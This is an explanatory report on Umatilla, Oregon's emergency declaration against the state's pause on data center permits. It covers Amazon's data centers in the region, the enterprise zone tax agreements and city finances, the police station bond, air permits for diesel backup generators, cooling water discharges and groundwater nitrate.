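# Umatilla, Oregon's emergency declaration over the state's pause on data center permits

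## Umatilla and the data centers around it, 2011 to 2025

On 20 October 2026 the city council of Umatilla, a small city on the Columbia River in northeastern Oregon, declared a state of emergency to protest the state's pause on permits for data centers. These are buildings full of computers that store data and run online services, including artificial intelligence. Eleven days earlier, Governor Tina Kotek had directed the Oregon Department of Environmental Quality (DEQ) to stop issuing air and water pollution permits for new or expanding data centers until July 2027. OPB, the state's public broadcaster, reported in *Oregon counties, cities say data center moratorium could cost them millions* (2026) that the council acted "due to the threat of widespread financial loss."

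Umatilla declared its emergency in response to the state's restrictions on data centers. OPB's *Gov. Kotek expands Oregon data center moratorium* (2026) describes the order as a pause in environmental permits, which Kotek added to a September halt on data centers on state land. The TechRadar headline of Udinmwen (2026), *Oregon city declares state of emergency over data center ban*, loosely calls the state's action a "ban" and, read alone, could suggest that Umatilla had expelled the data centers.

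### The city and its neighbors

Umatilla lies where the Umatilla River meets the Columbia, about three hours east of Portland. The city gives its population as 8,256. The census counts roughly 2,000 state prison inmates as residents, so fewer people vote and pay water bills than the population figure suggests. The city has the equivalent of 82 full-time staff and a total budget of $143 million, or about $17,000 per resident.

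Voters elect six unpaid councilors at large to staggered four-year terms. Mayor Caden Sipe, a high school shop teacher, presides over the council but votes only to break a tie, according to the City of Umatilla's *City Council* page. A city manager, Dave Stockdale, runs the administration. Three of the six council seats were due for election in November 2026, two weeks after the emergency vote.

Hermiston, a few miles south, has about 20,000 people and is the largest city in eastern Oregon. Boardman is to the west, down the Columbia in Morrow County, beside the Port of Morrow, a public port district with industrial land for sale. All three towns are in the Lower Umatilla Basin, the area of northern Morrow and Umatilla counties where the data centers cluster and nitrate pollutes the groundwater. Farmers there grow potatoes, onions and watermelons, many of them in circular irrigated fields.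 Ehrlich (2026) reported for OPB in *Why data centers pose an outsized threat to Eastern Oregon's air quality* that Umatilla has four data centers inside the city limits and three more in development, and that all but one belong to Amazon.

### What a hyperscale campus contains

Most of the data centers around Umatilla are hyperscale, meaning they are very large and usually consist of several buildings on a campus that one company runs for its own services. One complex has four buildings that together cover about as much ground as nine Walmart Supercenters. Umatilla County has about 80,000 people, and according to Ehrlich, the complex draws more than 100 megawatts, enough for about 80,000 homes.

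Most of what fills a data center keeps the servers powered and cool. Jeff Omelchuck, a retired head of an industry association, described the basic contents to the governor's Data Center Advisory Committee. His *Data Center Overview* (2026) lists racks of servers in alternating hot and cold aisles; transformers, switching gear, batteries, backup generators and diesel tanks for power; and fans, air ducts and cooling towers for cooling. Offices, security posts and a control room take up some of the remaining space.

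Nearly all the electricity that servers use turns into heat, which has to be removed. In cool climates, cloud companies often do this with outside air. Fans pull the air through filters and past water misters or a wet medium, where evaporation cools it. The air then passes through the server racks, and other fans blow it out warm. This takes little electricity beyond what the servers use and, by industry standards, little water. Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing arm, reported in its *Oregon Sustainability Fact Sheet* (2026) that its Oregon data centers used 0.12 liters of water per kilowatt-hour in 2025. Omelchuck gave 1.8 as the average for data centers generally. Because the sites are so big, the company still withdrew about 242 million gallons in the state that year.

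When the grid fails, batteries power a data center for about ten minutes before diesel generators take over. Each generator is the size of a train car, and a site has dozens or sometimes hundreds of them. Ehrlich (2026), in *How we reported the story about emissions from data center generators*, built a database of these generators from DEQ permits. Those at Amazon's 14 sites in the basin totaled about 3,700 megawatts. Each site needs a state air permit for its generators, so a governor can hold up a project on private land even after a city has welcomed it.

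A campus also needs a large, continuous area of flat land. When planners in Hermiston looked for sites for more campuses, they screened for single tracts of at least 100 acres.

### From one building to more than fifty

In 2008 Amazon, through a holding company called Vadata, paid $1.6 million for 80 acres at the Port of Morrow, where it planned a 120,000-square-foot data center. It stopped construction a year later. Oregon Business noted in *Amazon data centers up and running in Oregon* that Amazon had never discussed why. The local electric utility's chief executive, speaking of the first data center on its system without naming the customer, has attributed the halt to the Great Recession. Work resumed in 2011, and the data center was running by that autumn. According to county records cited in the Oregon Employment Department's *Another Data Center Opens in Oregon* (2011), it was expected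 to employ only five to ten people.

Umatilla was part of this development from the beginning. Vadata, an Amazon subsidiary, arranged to buy 9.79 acres from the Port of Umatilla, and Data Center Dynamics reported that it was building a data center there from prefabricated modules, like one of its sites at the Port of Morrow. Mission Critical's *Amazon subsidiary buying 10 acres of Port of Umatilla land* gives the probable reason for using separate sites. Developers thought the company wanted several identical centers, each with its own power source, so that a failure at one would not take down the rest.

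In November 2011 Amazon opened its "US West (Oregon)" region, the name under which it sells computing from Morrow and Umatilla counties. Amazon Web Services' *Stimulating the Eastern Oregon Economy Through AWS Investment* (2024) lists capital investment of $171 million for 2012, $941 million for 2016 and $4.85 billion for 2022. Its yearly figures from 2012 to 2022 add up to about $20.4 billion. The company's later fact sheet gives $54.8 billion for 2012 to 2025. If the two documents count the same things, Amazon invested about $34 billion in eastern Oregon data centers from 2023 to 2025, well over half of its total since 2012.

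Umatilla Electric Cooperative, the member-owned utility that serves Amazon in both counties, carried a load of about 300 megawatts in 2016 and about 1,400 in 2026. These figures come from *Earning the business by demonstrating network value*, an interview with the cooperative's chief executive, Robert Echenrode, by CoBank, a lender to rural utilities. Data centers make up 80 to 85 percent of the current load. They use about as much power as the 1,127 megawatts that McNary Dam, just upriver from the city, can generate with every turbine running.

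Amazon does not publish the electricity use of its individual sites, but its water figures allow a rough estimate for Oregon. It withdrew 914 million liters there in 2025, which at 0.12 liters per kilowatt-hour implies about 7.6 billion kilowatt-hours. *A Closer Look* (2026), by the environmental group Columbia Riverkeeper, put the cooperative's total deliveries for 2024 at 8.4 billion kilowatt-hours, of which 3.7 percent went to homes. The two figures are at least compatible, though the estimate is crude and the years differ.

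### Why the counts differ

Published counts of data centers in this part of Oregon range from 11 to 70, and all of them can be right. *Kotek's push against data centers unlikely to slow expansion in Eastern Oregon* (Sierra, 2026) gives a September 2026 figure of more than 50. *Understanding Oregon's Data Center Industry* (Wirkkala and Ferreira, 2026), which contains the two economists' preliminary findings for the governor's committee, gives the count of 70, based on a commercial database of facilities.

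| Count | What it counts | Area | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | Large data center sites, from DEQ permits | Lower Umatilla Basin | Ehrlich |
| At least 11, plus 2 under construction | Amazon campuses, some still expanding | Umatilla County and Boardman | Columbia Riverkeeper |
| About 45 | Hyperscale buildings | Lower Umatilla Basin | Ehrlich |
| More than 50 | Facilities online | Morrow and Umatilla counties | Sierra |
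| 70 | Operating facilities of every type | All of eastern Oregon | Wirkkala and Ferreira |

The counts differ mostly because some are of campuses and others are of buildings. Columbia Riverkeeper says an Amazon campus typically has at least four buildings, so 11 to 13 campuses would mean 44 to 52 buildings, perhaps more. That range includes the count of about 45 and is close to the count of more than 50.

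The figure of 70 covers a larger area, including Crook County, where Apple and Meta have data centers at Prineville; Wasco County, where Google has data centers at The Dalles; and Deschutes County. The widely circulated figure of 15.7 million square feet of data center space also includes Prineville and The Dalles, since it is the total for the whole region east of the Cascades. Wirkkala, of the consultancy ECOnorthwest, described it to legislators as 270 football fields. The two counties around Umatilla hold a large part of that space, but the presentation gives no exact share.

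Even so, the industry is concentrated in eastern Oregon, which has 70 of the state's 111 operating facilities and 71 percent of the floor space. Statewide totals also vary. Samayoa (2026), in *Data center uncertainty is making power grid planning difficult, experts say*, gave more than 120 and Omelchuck gave 123, while Wirkkala and Ferreira counted 144 by including projects that had not yet opened.

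### How much of it is for AI

Nobody outside Amazon can say how many of its Oregon data centers are dedicated to AI. At a legislative hearing on 8 September 2026, Representative Mark Gamba asked the company's representatives about generative AI. Sheena Sharma, an economic development manager at Amazon Web Services, answered that Amazon had been in eastern Oregon since before the "latest generative AI craze". Sierra reported that she would not comment on the number of data centers dedicated to AI.

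Accounts differ on whether the data centers are for AI. Kaleb Lay, policy director of the advocacy group Oregon Rural Action, told OPB's *Think Out Loud* (2026) that the local facilities are "predominantly hyperscale AI data centers." Six months earlier, Omelchuck's slides for the governor's committee had listed the number of AI data centers in Oregon as zero, followed by a question mark.

The disagreement is partly about words. Omelchuck used "AI data center" to mean a new type of campus, purpose-built since about 2020, with liquid-cooled racks and a demand for power that can reach a gigawatt or more. He classed Amazon's buildings near Umatilla as cloud hyperscale, the type that became common in the 2010s. But a building designed for cloud services can also house chips that train or run AI models, and customers can rent those chips from Amazon like any other computer. Even if Omelchuck is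 right about how Oregon's data centers were designed, that does not show that little AI runs in them.

Amazon's spending surged after 2022, during the AI boom, so a good part of the newer capacity probably serves AI. This evidence is circumstantial and doesn't show what percentage does. The older buildings clearly served other purposes, since Amazon was already spending close to a billion dollars a year in the area by 2014.

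### Why the companies came

Sierra (2025), in *Hermiston clears the way for data center industry*, wrote that cheap power, plentiful land and the Columbia's water drew Amazon. CoBank also cited fiber-optic links to the cables that cross the Pacific, several of which come ashore on the Oregon coast. Oregon has no sales tax, which is a real saving for a company that buys thousands of servers. The Port of Morrow site was also in an enterprise zone, where Oregon law lets local governments exempt new business property from property tax for a set number of years.

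Federal law is designed to prevent data centers from buying power from federal dams at the price that farmers pay. Since 1980 the Bonneville Power Administration, which sells the dams' output, has had to charge large new loads the cost of additional supply. For fiscal years 2022 and 2023 its wholesale rates were 3.49 cents per kilowatt-hour for established customers and 7.88 cents for power from new sources. The Umatilla cooperative eventually left the group through which it had bought its power. It now buys on the wholesale market and passes the cost on to the data centers.

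The cooperative could offer a predictable bill, with "not to exceed" prices for construction, and it kept three large mobile substations that could connect a new building quickly. Echenrode maintains that this arrangement shields the older members from the newcomers' costs. Columbia Riverkeeper, which wants a moratorium on new data centers, points out that the cooperative has raised residential rates at least three times in four years, most recently by 11 percent in October 2025. The increases do not refute Echenrode's claim, since rates can rise for many reasons, but they explain why some members doubt it.

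Local governments also wanted the business. Omelchuck lists reliable permitting and community acceptance among the things a cloud company looks for in a site, along with power, fiber and tax breaks. Umatilla had reason to accept data centers. Stockdale told Ehrlich that the city had gone about 25 years without a road construction project before 2018, when Amazon began building more there. County leaders quoted in the Hermiston Herald's *Eastern Oregon leaders praise data centers, look to future* (2025) valued the data centers as a significant and stable tax base.

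Josh Walton's house outside Umatilla faced a cornfield when the family built it, and now it faces the four white buildings of an Amazon campus. Walton never received a letter about the project because the property is 450 feet from the site, and officials were not required to notify anyone that far away. Ehrlich met Walton at the end of a reporting trip to the three towns, after spending three twelve-hour days looking for a resident who would speak on the record. People who worked for Amazon as guards or contractors, or had relatives who did, worried about angering a major employer.

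### Hermiston plans for more

Hermiston entered the data center industry late. In 2025, while Amazon was still building its first two data centers in the city, the council began considering a plan to add 810 acres to the urban growth boundary, the line Oregon law requires around each city to mark where urban development may go. A 2024 study for the city had found demand for more than 1,200 acres of data center land. Planners chose land south of Feedville Road, among rail lines and rural industry, where they expected fewer conflicts with houses and farms.

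On 25 August 2025 the council voted 6 to 1 for the findings behind the plan. City rules required a unanimous vote to take final action that night, so the council had to wait until 8 September, according to Citizen Portal's *Hermiston council adopts findings to expand urban growth boundary for hyperscale data* (2025), a machine-written summary of the meeting. In September the council annexed the land, about 800 acres, and gave it a "hyperscale data center" designation, according to Sierra's report. Councilor Jackie Linton cast the only vote against, citing the local water supply among other concerns. Mark Morgan, the assistant city manager, replied that any data center there would use piped water from the Columbia and might need less of it than farming does.

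The study projected more than 1,500 data center jobs over 20 years, but no company had committed to the land, and the council was zoning for tenants it hoped to attract. Statewide data only modestly support that hope. Wirkkala and Ferreira could identify only nine future facilities in eastern Oregon, enough to increase the region's floor space by 12 percent within five years, compared with 80 percent in western Oregon. Lay, however, spoke of thousands more acres on the way in the two counties. Land that a city has zoned but no company has claimed would probably not appear in a database of planned buildings, so the two accounts may describe different stages of the same growth.

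## What data centers pay the city, and what they are excused

The owner of a new data center in Umatilla can be exempt from property tax on the building and servers, but not the land, for 15 years after it opens. In exchange, the owner makes payments negotiated with the city and Umatilla County. Oregon law allows this arrangement in an enterprise zone, although a bill Kotek signed in 2026 has paused the state's tax breaks for data centers.

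### How an exemption comes about

The city and the county sponsor the Greater Umatilla Enterprise Zone. On 4 October 2022, the city council considered two agreements with Amazon Data Services, an Amazon subsidiary, each for a new campus. The agreement for the southern campus, about 234 acres and code-named PDX 194, came with Resolution 09-2023. The City of Umatilla's *Umatilla City Council Meeting Agenda* (2022) contains the full text of that agreement.

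Amazon first files a state application and signs a "first-source" hiring agreement for the permanent jobs. The city council and the county commissioners each pass a resolution approving the exemption. The two sponsors (the city and the county) and the county assessor then ask the state's business development department to confirm that the paperwork is sufficient and that the county is a "qualified rural county." After the department confirms both, the sponsors and the assessor countersign the application, which certifies the company for the exemption. The school and fire districts, which also depend on property tax, don't sign the application.

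The exemption covers buildings, machinery and servers. It applies during construction and for 15 tax years once the campus is in service, a period that the city and county chose. Later purchases for the same site, including replacement servers, are exempt too. To qualify, Amazon had to invest more than $200 million and pay its employees more than 130 percent of the county's average wage.

Amazon's largest regular payment is $5 a year for each square foot of data center with an occupancy permit, with a minimum of $2 million a year for the campus. It also pays property tax at the ordinary rate on a set value, which was $27.3 million in 2023 and rises 3 percent a year, regardless of what the campus is worth. Smaller annual fees go to the fire district and the schools. Amazon also makes a single payment of $5 million, intended for public capital projects, within 60 days of starting construction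 on the first building.

The city and county split the floor-space payment and the $5 million equally. From its half of the $5 million, the county gives the city $500,000 for water and sewer work on Lind Road. The county distributes the tax on the fixed amount among the local taxing districts.

Amazon can end the agreement at any time without giving a reason, but the city and county can end it only if Amazon defaults and fails to fix the default. The agreement caps Amazon's liability at $3 million or the benefit it has received, whichever is less. The clause on events outside the parties' control expressly includes a moratorium by a government agency, so a state pause would probably suspend any obligation it kept Amazon from meeting.

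The agreement is a public record, but the city and county have to notify Amazon and give it time to object before they release other documents about the company. Critics have also attacked the widespread use of non-disclosure agreements, according to OPB's *Eastern Oregon governments petition court to lift Kotek’s data center pause* (2026).

### One building in dollars

Suppose one 250,000-square-foot building was in service on the PDX 194 campus for the 2026 tax year, and the building and its contents were worth $1 billion. That value is roughly what Amazon has spent per building in eastern Oregon, based on its reported investment and published building counts. Suppose also that the combined tax rate was $15 per $1,000 of value, the most that Oregon's limits allow local districts to charge together, excluding voter-approved bonds. The real rate may be lower.

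| Item | How it is worked out | Amount for the year |
|---|---|---|
| Tax without the exemption | $1 billion at $15 per $1,000 | $15,000,000 |
| Floor-space payment | 250,000 square feet at $5 is $1.25 million, so the $2 million minimum applies | $2,000,000 |
| Tax on the fixed amount | $29,851,307 at $15 per $1,000 | $447,770 |
| Fire district fee | Fixed in the agreement | $59,703 |
| School fee | Fixed in the agreement | $59,703 |
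| Total payments | | $2,567,176 |
| Amazon's net saving | | $12,432,824 |

Amazon would be excused from $15 million in taxes and would pay about $2.6 million instead, or 17 cents for each dollar excused. Spreading the one-time $5 million payment over 15 years would add about two cents per dollar.

The share of the ordinary tax that the payments cover depends heavily on the value of the property. At $200 million, the tax would be $3 million and the same payments would cover 86 percent of it. Four buildings worth $1 billion each would owe $60 million in tax, and payments of about $5.6 million would cover about 9 percent of it. If Amazon fills a building with more expensive chips, it is excused from more tax while its floor-space payment stays the same.

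The city gives up a smaller share of its own revenue than these totals suggest. In the City of Umatilla's *Adopted 2025-2026 Budget* (2025), Stockdale attributed a loss of about $300,000 in property tax to a 6 percent fall in assessed value (about $107 million) and an expected further fall of 3 percent. That implies the city collects roughly $2 to $3 per $1,000 of assessed value. Fully taxing the $1 billion building would bring the city $2 million to $3 million. Under the agreement, it would get $1 million, its half of the floor-space payment, plus a little from the tax on the fixed amount.

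By this estimate, the city forgoes about half to two-thirds of its own tax on the building, while the local districts together forgo more than four-fifths. The city and county approve the exemption and also keep the largest payment, so they have a stronger reason to agree to it than the other districts would.

### The Sabey campus

In August 2023 the county commissioners and the city council considered a similar agreement with Sabey, a data center developer, for a campus of about 60 acres. The agreement required Sabey to invest at least $200 million and hire at least ten full-time employees, with average pay and benefits of 130 percent of the county's average wage. Umatilla County's *Enterprise Zone Agreement* (2023) lists the payments and the plan for dividing them.

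| Sabey's payment | Amount | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| After the state confirms eligibility | $250,000, once | City and county, half each |
| After the first occupancy permit | $950,000, once | City and county, half each |
| Up to two years after that | $1.2 million, once | City and county, half each |
| Community investment | $2 million in three installments | The hospital district's new clinic and the county's river trail, half each |
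| Floor space | $5 per square foot a year, at least $1 million | City and county, half each |
| Regional fee | Tax on $25 million of value, rising 3 percent a year | Local taxing districts, through the county |
| Public safety fee | $58,000 a year, rising 3 percent a year | Rural fire district |
| Student success fee | $85,000 a year, rising 3 percent a year | School district |

The city directly receives $1.2 million in one-time payments and at least $500,000 a year once the campus is open. The county gets the same, plus $1 million for its trail. As in the Amazon agreement, most of the money arrives only after a building has an occupancy permit.

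### The police station bond

Umatilla's police station was an old triple-wide mobile home, too small for the department. The city wanted to replace it with a building of about 14,000 square feet, and under the agreements with Amazon and Sabey, it could have the companies pay most of the cost.

Under both agreements, when voters approve a new bond for certain purposes, including public safety, the company contributes what it would have owed toward that bond without its exemption. To collect this money, the city needed a general obligation bond, which requires voter approval and is repaid with property taxes. It could have taken out an ordinary loan instead, but the companies would have owed nothing extra.

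The city put a police station bond, Measure 30-167, to voters earlier in 2025, and it appears to have failed. When the council considered a second bond in August, Kip Barron, who lives just outside the city, told councilors that failed measures shouldn't return unchanged. The second bond, on the 4 November 2025 ballot, was for $19.8 million over 20 years. The city estimated that companies in the zone would pay 93.5 percent of the cost and the median residential taxpayer about $35 a year.

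These estimates also roughly indicate how much property is exempt. The city expected an average tax rate of 27 cents per $1,000. Repaying the principal alone over 20 years at that rate would require a tax base of about $3.7 billion. The city's budget figures imply that its tax roll was about $1.7 billion, less than half that amount. Some of the difference may be expected growth, but much of it is presumably data center property exempt from ordinary taxes.

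The council also offered to spare homeowners the $35 by approving a "public safety center credit" for residential accounts on 5 August, available only if the bond passed. In the city's press release on the measure, Stockdale said residents had made clear that cost was a priority and that their bond payments "will be offset." According to the City of Umatilla's *City Council Recap* (2025) for that meeting, Barron joked that the credit might look like "buying a vote" but saw no wrongdoing.

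The legal question came up on 16 September, when the council considered a resolution supporting the bond. Oregon election law (ORS 260.665) prohibits soliciting votes with monetary incentives, and someone at the meeting asked whether the credit did that. City staff answered that the League of Oregon Cities, an association of city governments, had reviewed the matter and found no legal problem. The Secretary of State's office was checking the city's informational materials, but it does not comment on legal interpretations in that process, according to the City of Umatilla's *City Council Recap* (2025) for September. The council approved the resolution.

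That answer was not a ruling. In the city's favor, the credit was for residential accounts in general, regardless of how anyone had voted. But residents would get it only if the measure passed, which gave them a financial reason to vote yes, apart from the merits of the police station.

Voters approved the bond, according to *Eastern Oregon City Warns Data Center Freeze Could Cost Homeowners Tax Relief* (Megaw, 2026). The city was counting on industrial developers to help pay for the homeowners' tax relief. If the state delays the developers' projects, that money could be delayed too.

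### How much of the budget comes from data centers

The City of Umatilla expected about $6.2 million in payments in lieu of taxes for the fiscal year from July 2025 to June 2026. About $2.5 million was to come from two facilities in the enterprise zone, and the other $3.66 million under the Strategic Investment Program, a separate state tax-break program. In its previous year's budget, the city linked revenue from both programs to Amazon's data centers.

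One of the two enterprise zone facilities would soon make its first payment, of roughly $1 million. The budget message does not name the facility, but the amount matches the city's half of the $2 million minimum in the 2022 agreement.

The $6.2 million equals about 29 percent of the city's $21 million General Fund budget, which pays for services including police, parks and administration. It is less than 6 percent of the city's total revenue of $108.9 million. The first percentage better shows how much everyday services depend on data centers, because grants, loans and transfers between the city's own funds inflate the total. More than 60 percent of the city's total budget was for capital projects.

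Even 29 percent is probably an underestimate. It leaves out the ordinary property tax from one data center campus no longer in the enterprise zone, and anything the companies pay for city services or contribute to construction.

That campus also shows the drawback of relying on ordinary tax. Assessed value fell for the first time in more than a decade, mainly because the campus's owner was removing old servers from the tax roll while others lost value with age. Stockdale called the payments in lieu of taxes "relatively predictable" by comparison. They are based on floor space, so they don't shrink as the servers get older. The city gives up much of the tax on new equipment but gets a steadier income.

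Stockdale did not expect any company to leave either tax-break program and join the tax roll before 2033. Until then, growth in the city's data center income has to come largely from new buildings. In the 2025 budget message, Stockdale predicted that payments would rise as more companies in the zone began construction and received occupancy permits.

Some of the city's spending also serves the data centers. The budget included $25 million toward a new intake on the Columbia River, a joint project with private industry and the Confederated Tribes of the Umatilla Indian Reservation. The intake would supply river water for cooling data centers and provide the first facilities for the city's future drinking water system.

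The city has been looking for other sources of money. By May 2026 it had created an urban renewal agency and was considering two renewal plans, according to Umatilla County's *Minutes* (2026). Urban renewal would let Umatilla fund construction from the growth in property tax revenue within a chosen area, but it would take future revenue from the other taxing districts and would still depend on rising property values.

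### Whether the city gets a good deal

Beyond the annual payments, city officials credited Amazon in the 2024–25 budget with investing millions of dollars in city infrastructure "at little-to-no cost to the City" and with partnering with colleges, schools and fire districts. Megaw said the permit pause put about $12 million in developer-funded water improvements at risk. Umatilla's population grew by 11.5 percent from 2020 to 2024, the tenth-fastest rate among Oregon cities with more than 1,000 people. The data centers may have contributed to that growth, but the figure alone doesn't show how much.

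Jim Doherty, a rancher and former commissioner in neighboring Morrow County, thinks the companies get too much. He told Sierra that when they pay "10 cents on the dollar" and give another 10 cents, "that's not philanthropy." He wasn't referring specifically to Umatilla's agreements, but paying 10 cents on the dollar is plausible there. In the worked example, four billion-dollar buildings would bring in about nine cents for each dollar of tax that would otherwise be owed, though a campus with cheaper or older equipment would bring in more.

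Doherty's point about philanthropy also has some support in the 2022 agreement. Amazon can subtract approved gifts to local charities from what it owes the city and county, up to $150,000 a year. The first $25,000 of each year's giving doesn't count. If Amazon gave $175,000, it would spend only $25,000 more than if it gave nothing, and the city and county would each receive $75,000 less.

The jobs pay well by local standards, but there are few of them for the money invested. Sabey's minimum works out to one job for every $20 million. The City of Umatilla (2021) predicted that two new Amazon campuses would bring more than 200 local jobs, a substantial number for so small a city, and about eight years of construction work. However, the 2022 agreement sets no number of jobs.

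Much of the disagreement is about what Amazon would have done without the exemption. If it would have built in Umatilla anyway, the excused tax is a loss to local services. If it would have gone elsewhere, most of that tax would never have existed, and even nine cents on the dollar is a gain. Amazon had other reasons to choose the area, including power, land and water, so the exemption probably wasn't the only draw. The campus that left the enterprise zone is still replacing its servers, which suggests that a data center can remain worth running at the full tax rate. This is weaker evidence of where a company would build a new one, since other places can offer exemptions too.

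Some residents worried that Umatilla relied too heavily on the data center industry's money, and Mary Cahill raised the question with the council in October 2026. "I'm concerned (over) how much money we've been spending," Cahill said, according to OPB. City staff replied that data centers were a source of revenue. A city can profit from each new data center and still make plans that depend on the next one.

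## Air and water permits and the pollution disputes behind them

Besides the air permit for its diesel generators, a data center may need DEQ's permission to put used cooling water into a canal or onto a field. Kotek's October order paused both kinds of permit.

### Permits for the generators

The generators need an air permit because burning diesel produces nitrogen oxides, which help form smog, along with carbon monoxide and particles fine enough to lodge in the lungs and enter the bloodstream. Loyd (2026), in *Data Center Air Quality Permitting*, explained DEQ's rules to the governor's Data Center Advisory Committee on 31 July 2026. The permit keeps each site below 100 tons a year of pollutants such as nitrogen oxides. Above that level, a site would count as a major source of pollution and face stricter requirements, but no data center in Oregon counts as one.

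A company first sends DEQ an application describing its generators. Since 2018, new facilities have also had to assess the health risk from their toxic emissions, and since 2021 they have had to show that the surrounding air will still meet quality standards. For a proposed campus in Washington County, for example, Aligned Data Centers submitted a plan for modeling the emissions and assessing the risk. DEQ then drafts a permit and asks for public comment. It opened a comment period in September 2026 for another Amazon site near Boardman, according to Sierra. After the comment period, the agency decides whether to issue the permit. The permit limits emissions and operating hours or fuel use, and it requires testing and regular reports.

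A generator can run for no more than 100 hours a year outside emergencies, and most permits set a lower limit. Those hours cover maintenance and testing, and can include up to 50 hours of "dispatch operation", in which a data center runs on its own generators to relieve the grid. Most Oregon permits don't currently allow dispatch operation.

Amazon says it runs its generators about 12 hours a year, almost entirely for testing. That is plausible, since Loyd described a typical routine of a 30-minute test every two weeks, or 13 hours a year, plus an annual test under load. Doherty, the former Morrow County commissioner, told Sierra that the company runs them far more than 12 hours. The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to, because the 12 hours presumably apply to each generator. If a site tested 100 generators one at a time, a neighbor could hear an engine running for 1,200 hours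 a year.

The permitted capacity of backup generators at Oregon data centers rose from 135 megawatts in 2012 to 5,881 in 2025, by DEQ's count. It stayed at 776 megawatts from 2013 to 2017, doubled in 2018 and has grown every year since. In 2026 it was 6,328 megawatts, spread across 2,482 large generators on 39 campuses. Amazon's sites in the Lower Umatilla Basin have more than half of that capacity.

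### What a blackout could do to the air

DEQ does not regulate how data centers run their generators in an emergency, except that a site's annual emissions must stay under 100 tons. In a blackout, a cluster of data centers would run its generators all at once. In July 2026, Ehrlich reported for OPB that Oregon regulators had never modeled that risk. Washington's regulators were already modeling it for their own clusters.

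Ehrlich estimated emissions from the 14 Amazon sites in the basin, leaving out the cleaner generators, known as Tier 4, at four of them. Two outside groups then used Ehrlich's generator database to project emissions under a range of conditions: Uptime Institute, a consultancy for data center operators, and the Better Data Center Project, which campaigns for cleaner data centers. At the low end, Ehrlich found, a blackout at all 14 sites would release about 9 tons of nitrogen oxides an hour. That is as much as 38,000 semi-trucks produce in an hour of driving, and about twice the output of all the vehicles on Oregon's roads.

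Amazon objected to Ehrlich's early calculations, which contained an error. It did not challenge the final calculations but disputed their premise. A company spokesperson said the Umatilla Electric Cooperative had never lost power across its whole territory in 89 years. Two weeks later a wildfire cut power to a neighboring cooperative's entire territory for about an hour, so such an outage is possible in the region, though not necessarily likely in any given year.

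The estimate also covers only what would leave the exhaust pipes. Nobody has modeled how much of it people in Umatilla or Boardman would breathe, which depends on the wind, the height of the exhaust stacks and the length of the outage. Ali Mirzakhalili, DEQ's air quality administrator, nevertheless expected the cumulative impact of many generators running at once to be "incredibly high."

The annual limits would do little to restrain emissions during a short blackout. If the 9 tons came equally from all 14 sites, each site would have to run continuously for more than six days to reach 100 tons. The permits also limit each campus to around 700,000 gallons of fuel a year. Mirzakhalili thought Amazon would exceed that in a long emergency and told Ehrlich that "we're not going to stop that."

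Pollution controls can cut a generator's emissions by about 90 percent, but a generator with them can cost more than $1 million, almost twice the price of a standard one. State and federal rules don't require these controls on emergency generators because they run so rarely. In 2025 DEQ began offering a faster permit to companies that install the controls, but it had issued none by the end of July 2026. Amazon said all its new data centers would have generators with pollution controls but did not say whether it would replace its old generators. A pause on new permits prevents companies from adding generators but does not remove the older, dirtier ones.

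Local officials have mostly left the question to the state. Morgan, Hermiston's assistant city manager, told Ehrlich that "we're not air quality experts." Stockdale acknowledged the risk and was working on a battery storage project that could power Umatilla's data centers in a blackout, but slow negotiations with state land use regulators had stalled it. The governor's committee put air quality on its agenda only after OPB asked the governor's office about it.

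### Where Umatilla's cooling water goes

Evaporative cooling uses up most of the water but leaves its dissolved salts and minerals behind. These become more concentrated as a data center recirculates the water, until the operator has to drain some and add fresh water. The drained water, called blowdown, may also be warm and contain chemicals that prevent scale, corrosion and microbial growth.

A data center can dispose of its wastewater under its own DEQ permit or through a city sewer, according to *Water Quality Permitting for Data Centers* (Kucinski, 2026). A general permit, which sets standard terms for similar facilities, covers up to 25,000 gallons a day onto land or 500,000 gallons a day into surface water. Larger discharges need a permit written for the site. Data centers in six Oregon cities, including Umatilla, use the city sewer. The city authorizes those discharges and must meet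 the terms of its own DEQ permit.

Umatilla first sent the cooling water to its sewage plant. Whenever the temperature rose above 80 degrees, wastewater flow increased by 65 percent, according to J-U-B Engineers' *Umatilla Industrial Discharge Facility*. The firm designed a pipeline more than two miles long that takes the water to an irrigation canal instead, where it mixes with a much larger flow and farmers reuse it. The pipeline spared the city a large upgrade to the plant, but the city needed a new permit because it was now releasing industrial wastewater into a canal.

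Because the city holds that permit, it is responsible for the water its data centers discard. In its *Pre-Enforcement Notice* (2024), Oregon DEQ held the city responsible for six violations at the canal in September and October 2023. Three were for water that was too alkaline and three for too much chlorine, which on one day reached 0.18 milligrams per liter against a limit of 0.05. The amounts of water were small. On the days of the alkalinity violations, they were at most 33,000 gallons, compared with a measured stream flow of about 40 million gallons. DEQ still put all six violations in its most serious class and referred them for formal enforcement.

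Each additional data center can bring more water, more heat and different chemicals than the city's permit allows. When that happens, the city has to ask DEQ to change the permit, and DEQ has to determine whether the canal or the sewage plant can take the extra load. Kucinski told the governor's committee that some data centers were reluctant to reveal their water source, recirculation rates and additives, and that DEQ can't complete its analysis without this information. In the Oregon Governor's Data Center Advisory Committee's *Data Center Advisory Committee Session 2* (2026), Kucinski also described new arrangements in which a company owns the treatment system while the city holds the permit. DEQ doesn't oppose these arrangements, but the legal questions take time to resolve.

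### How much of the nitrate comes from data centers

The state designated the Lower Umatilla Basin a groundwater management area in 1990 because of nitrate pollution, long before Amazon arrived. Nitrate is especially dangerous to infants because it can make their blood less able to carry oxygen. Since 2024 the Oregon Health Authority has found unsafe levels in at least 634 household wells, some with nearly ten times the federal limit of 10 milligrams per liter.

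Oregon DEQ attributes most of the nitrate in the groundwater to farming. Richerson (2011) calculated how much nitrogen each source added to the groundwater in *Estimation of Nitrogen Sources, Nitrogen Applied, And Nitrogen Leached to Groundwater*. DEQ's *Nitrate Contamination* page gives a somewhat different breakdown, also from a 2011 analysis.

| Source of nitrate | Richerson | Oregon DEQ's page |
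|---|---|---|
| Irrigated farmland | 81.6% | About 70% |
| Large dairy and cattle farms | 0.7% | About 13% |
| Pastures | 8.1% | About 8% |
| Food-processing wastewater | 4.6% | About 5% |
| Septic systems and other sources | 5.2% | About 5% |

The two versions probably differ mainly in how they count manure. Richerson counted manure as part of irrigated farming when farmers spread it on irrigated crops, where about 90 percent of it went. Farmland and livestock together come to 82 or 83 percent in both versions.

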